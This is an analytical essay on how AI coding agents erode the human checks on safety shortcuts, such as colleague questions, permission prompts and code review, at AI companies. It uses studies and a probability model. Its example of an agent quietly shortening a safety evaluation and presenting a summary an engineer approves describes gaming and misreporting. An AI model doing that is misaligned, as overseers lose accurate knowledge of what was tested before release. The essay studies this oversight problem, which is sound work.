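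In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them complete a coding task with an AI assistant. The tasks involved security risks, but the instructions did not mention security. None of the 14 mentioned it in their first request to the assistant, although they had just discussed it in the interview. Two caught flaws unprompted, one by noticing that the assistant's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile and the other by asking the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either did not check for security or accepted code that was still insecure, and experience made no reliable difference to the results.

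Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Their measurements support only the narrower claim that these 14 engineers did not ask for security and mostly did not look for it afterwards. Nobody wrote the same code by hand for comparison, so the engineers might have overlooked security even without an assistant. One participant also said he would not have accepted such code in his actual job.

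The consideration model assumed that nobody chooses an unsafe option without considering it. With an agent, that assumption fails, because an engineer can approve a summary without noticing that the agent ran only part of the test. The model needs a new form:

P(unsafe release) = P(agent takes the shortcut) × [P(missed) + P(noticed) × P(accepted if noticed)]

Companies A and B both started out shortening 2 per cent of late tests, but leads who thought of the shortcut took it 40 per cent of the time at A and only 2.5 per cent at B. Suppose that agents at both companies now shorten 10 in every 100 late tests, and that leads miss half of these and accept the rest as often as they used to take the shortcut themselves. Company A's rate becomes 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 7 per cent. Company B's becomes 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.025), or about 5 per cent. Company A is no longer protected by its leads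 rarely thinking of the shortcut. Company B's leads disapprove of it as strongly as before, but they can't reject the shortened tests they miss.

Even if a lead notices that the agent has run the smaller test, the release will go ahead on Tuesday unless she intervenes. Research on defaults suggests that she would accept more shortcuts this way than if she had to order them herself, but that is an inference from other settings.

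### Approving an act and doing it

There is better data on how carefully people check an agent's individual steps before approving them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling the testers which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

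Anthropic published these results to justify replacing users' approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in finding that people did badly. The testers were working in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. The decline over the session is harder to attribute to the setting, though testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been the less careful ones.

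Users looked harder at larger proposals. They rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, though presumably often because they preferred another design. If the same is true of safety tests, an agent that has to include "run 400 of the 2,000 cases" in its plan would meet more resistance than one that asks permission for each command.

Delegating work can make people more willing to act dishonestly, as well as less attentive. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran experiments in which people could cheat directly or through a machine. They cheated more through the machine, whether or not they had chosen to delegate. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, over 80 per cent cheated when they only had to set a goal, and fewer did when they had to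 state the rules the machine should follow. Setting a goal let them get a dishonest result without asking for one. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* notes that delegating to other people can also make the delegator feel less guilty.

An engineer who would never delete 1,600 of an evaluation's 2,000 cases herself might tell an agent to "get the evaluation done by Monday night" and not ask how it did so. That instruction sets a goal, while "run all 2,000 cases" sets a rule. The experiments did not cover this case, since their participants were not professionals with colleagues and a reputation, but they do suggest that private conviction restrains people less when someone or something else carries out the act.

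### Questions that colleagues no longer hear

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and used software to analyse 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code. Staff now went to Claude first with questions they used to take to colleagues. One employee estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions now went to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often. About half said the way their team collaborated had not changed.

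The respondents chose to take part and were not anonymous. Staff might exaggerate Claude's benefits to please the employer that sells it, but they have less reason to invent a loss of contact with colleagues. The study is also old for this industry. When it took place, more than half of respondents said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude.

OpenAI's evidence is newer and does not rely on people's memories. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

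Neither company measured whether anyone became less careful as a result. Under the policing account, we would expect this, because colleagues learn what someone is doing when she asks them for help. Suppose the engineer with the late test would once have asked colleagues two technical questions about shortening it, each with a 30 per cent chance of leading a colleague to ask why. The chance of at least one colleague asking was 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. If 85 per cent of her questions now go to Claude, that chance falls to 1 − 0.955², or about 9 per cent. This is well below the 40 per cent threshold under which she took the shortcut in the earlier example.

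An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described the same loss without mentioning safety. The employee said that work used to run on small favours between people, each creating "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", and that Claude is faster but creates no debt. On the policing account, that debt is part of why a colleague's disapproval matters.

Newcomers may lose the most, because a recruit who asks an agent how to run the evaluation learns the commands but doesn't hear what the team thinks of people who cut it short.

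One employee in Anthropic's study depended on colleagues 80 per cent less but still took the crucial remaining questions to them, which ought to include whether to release a model. However, engineers decide for themselves which questions are crucial, and "how do I make this test run faster?" sounds routine. Agents also keep a record of what people ask them, whereas chats in the corridor go unrecorded. If teammates could read those records, they might notice shortcuts more easily than before, at least until engineers learned to word their requests carefully.

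### More changes than anyone can read

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. An engineer who went from one hour of review a day to four would still have only half as much time for each line. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says that only 16 per cent of the company's proposed changes received substantive comments before the AI reviewer was introduced, and that 54 per cent do now. A person still has to approve each change.

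Automatic review may well be better at catching bugs, but it could weaken safety norms. An engineer may fix whatever the software flags without feeling embarrassed, and a human approver may take a clean automatic review as permission not to read the code.

The best evidence on whether reviewers relax over time comes from open-source projects. Over seven months, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

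Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to approving, much as engineers at NASA got used to damaged seals. They admit that the agents may simply have improved, since all of them received updates that year and nobody measured the quality of their code. Their main argument against this is that reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so the decline in vigilance is an interpretation of the measured rise in approvals and fall in comments.

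In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, and 84 per cent had no visible human participation, though people may have read some of them without leaving a trace. Comparing them with changes proposed by humans in the same projects is fairer and gives a less dramatic result.

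| Changes in the same projects | By AI agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Some review on record | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Share of people's comments that were commands to agents or other software | 34% | 6% |

People took part in reviews of agents' changes about as often as in reviews of human work. But a third of their comments on agents' changes told software what to do next, while reviewers of human work mostly addressed the author.

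Other studies suggest the opposite. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. More rounds could mean more care or more mistakes to correct. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that much of this research uses one dataset, AIDev, and reaches opposite conclusions about review effort depending on which agents and projects are included. Yu and Duma both used AIDev, so their results are not independent. Neither examined reviews inside an AI company, where reviewers know one another and the code is not public.

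### Whose shortcut it was

An agent can give an engineer an excuse, as the coin did in Bicchieri and Chavez's experiment, where people could pass off greed as bad luck. If a colleague finds that a test ran only 400 cases, the engineer can say that the agent chose the number, and this may be true. Colleagues who can't tell whether she asked for it, failed to notice it or noticed and kept quiet will probably blame her less, so the social penalty (s in the policing formula) falls, as does the chance of being noticed. She may not know which of these happened either. Another Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

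No study has measured how colleagues assign blame in such cases inside AI companies, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is little research even on how individual reviewers judge agents' work. One anecdote suggests that people's expectations still matter. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Kai, an engineer at a customer company, lets the agent work on all his own code without asking permission, but when it reviews another person's change on his behalf, he switches back and checks each comment himself. Kai is one person and the page advertises the product, but he takes more care when other people will see the result under his name.

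Some open-source projects have tried to restore that link with policies that generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and answer for the result. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough*, projects with such policies see more disclosure and longer exchanges in review, but this may be because projects that were already careful are more likely to adopt them. An AI company could go further and require anyone who submits an agent's work to state in their own words which checks the agent ran and which it left out, though they could still ask the agent to write the statement.
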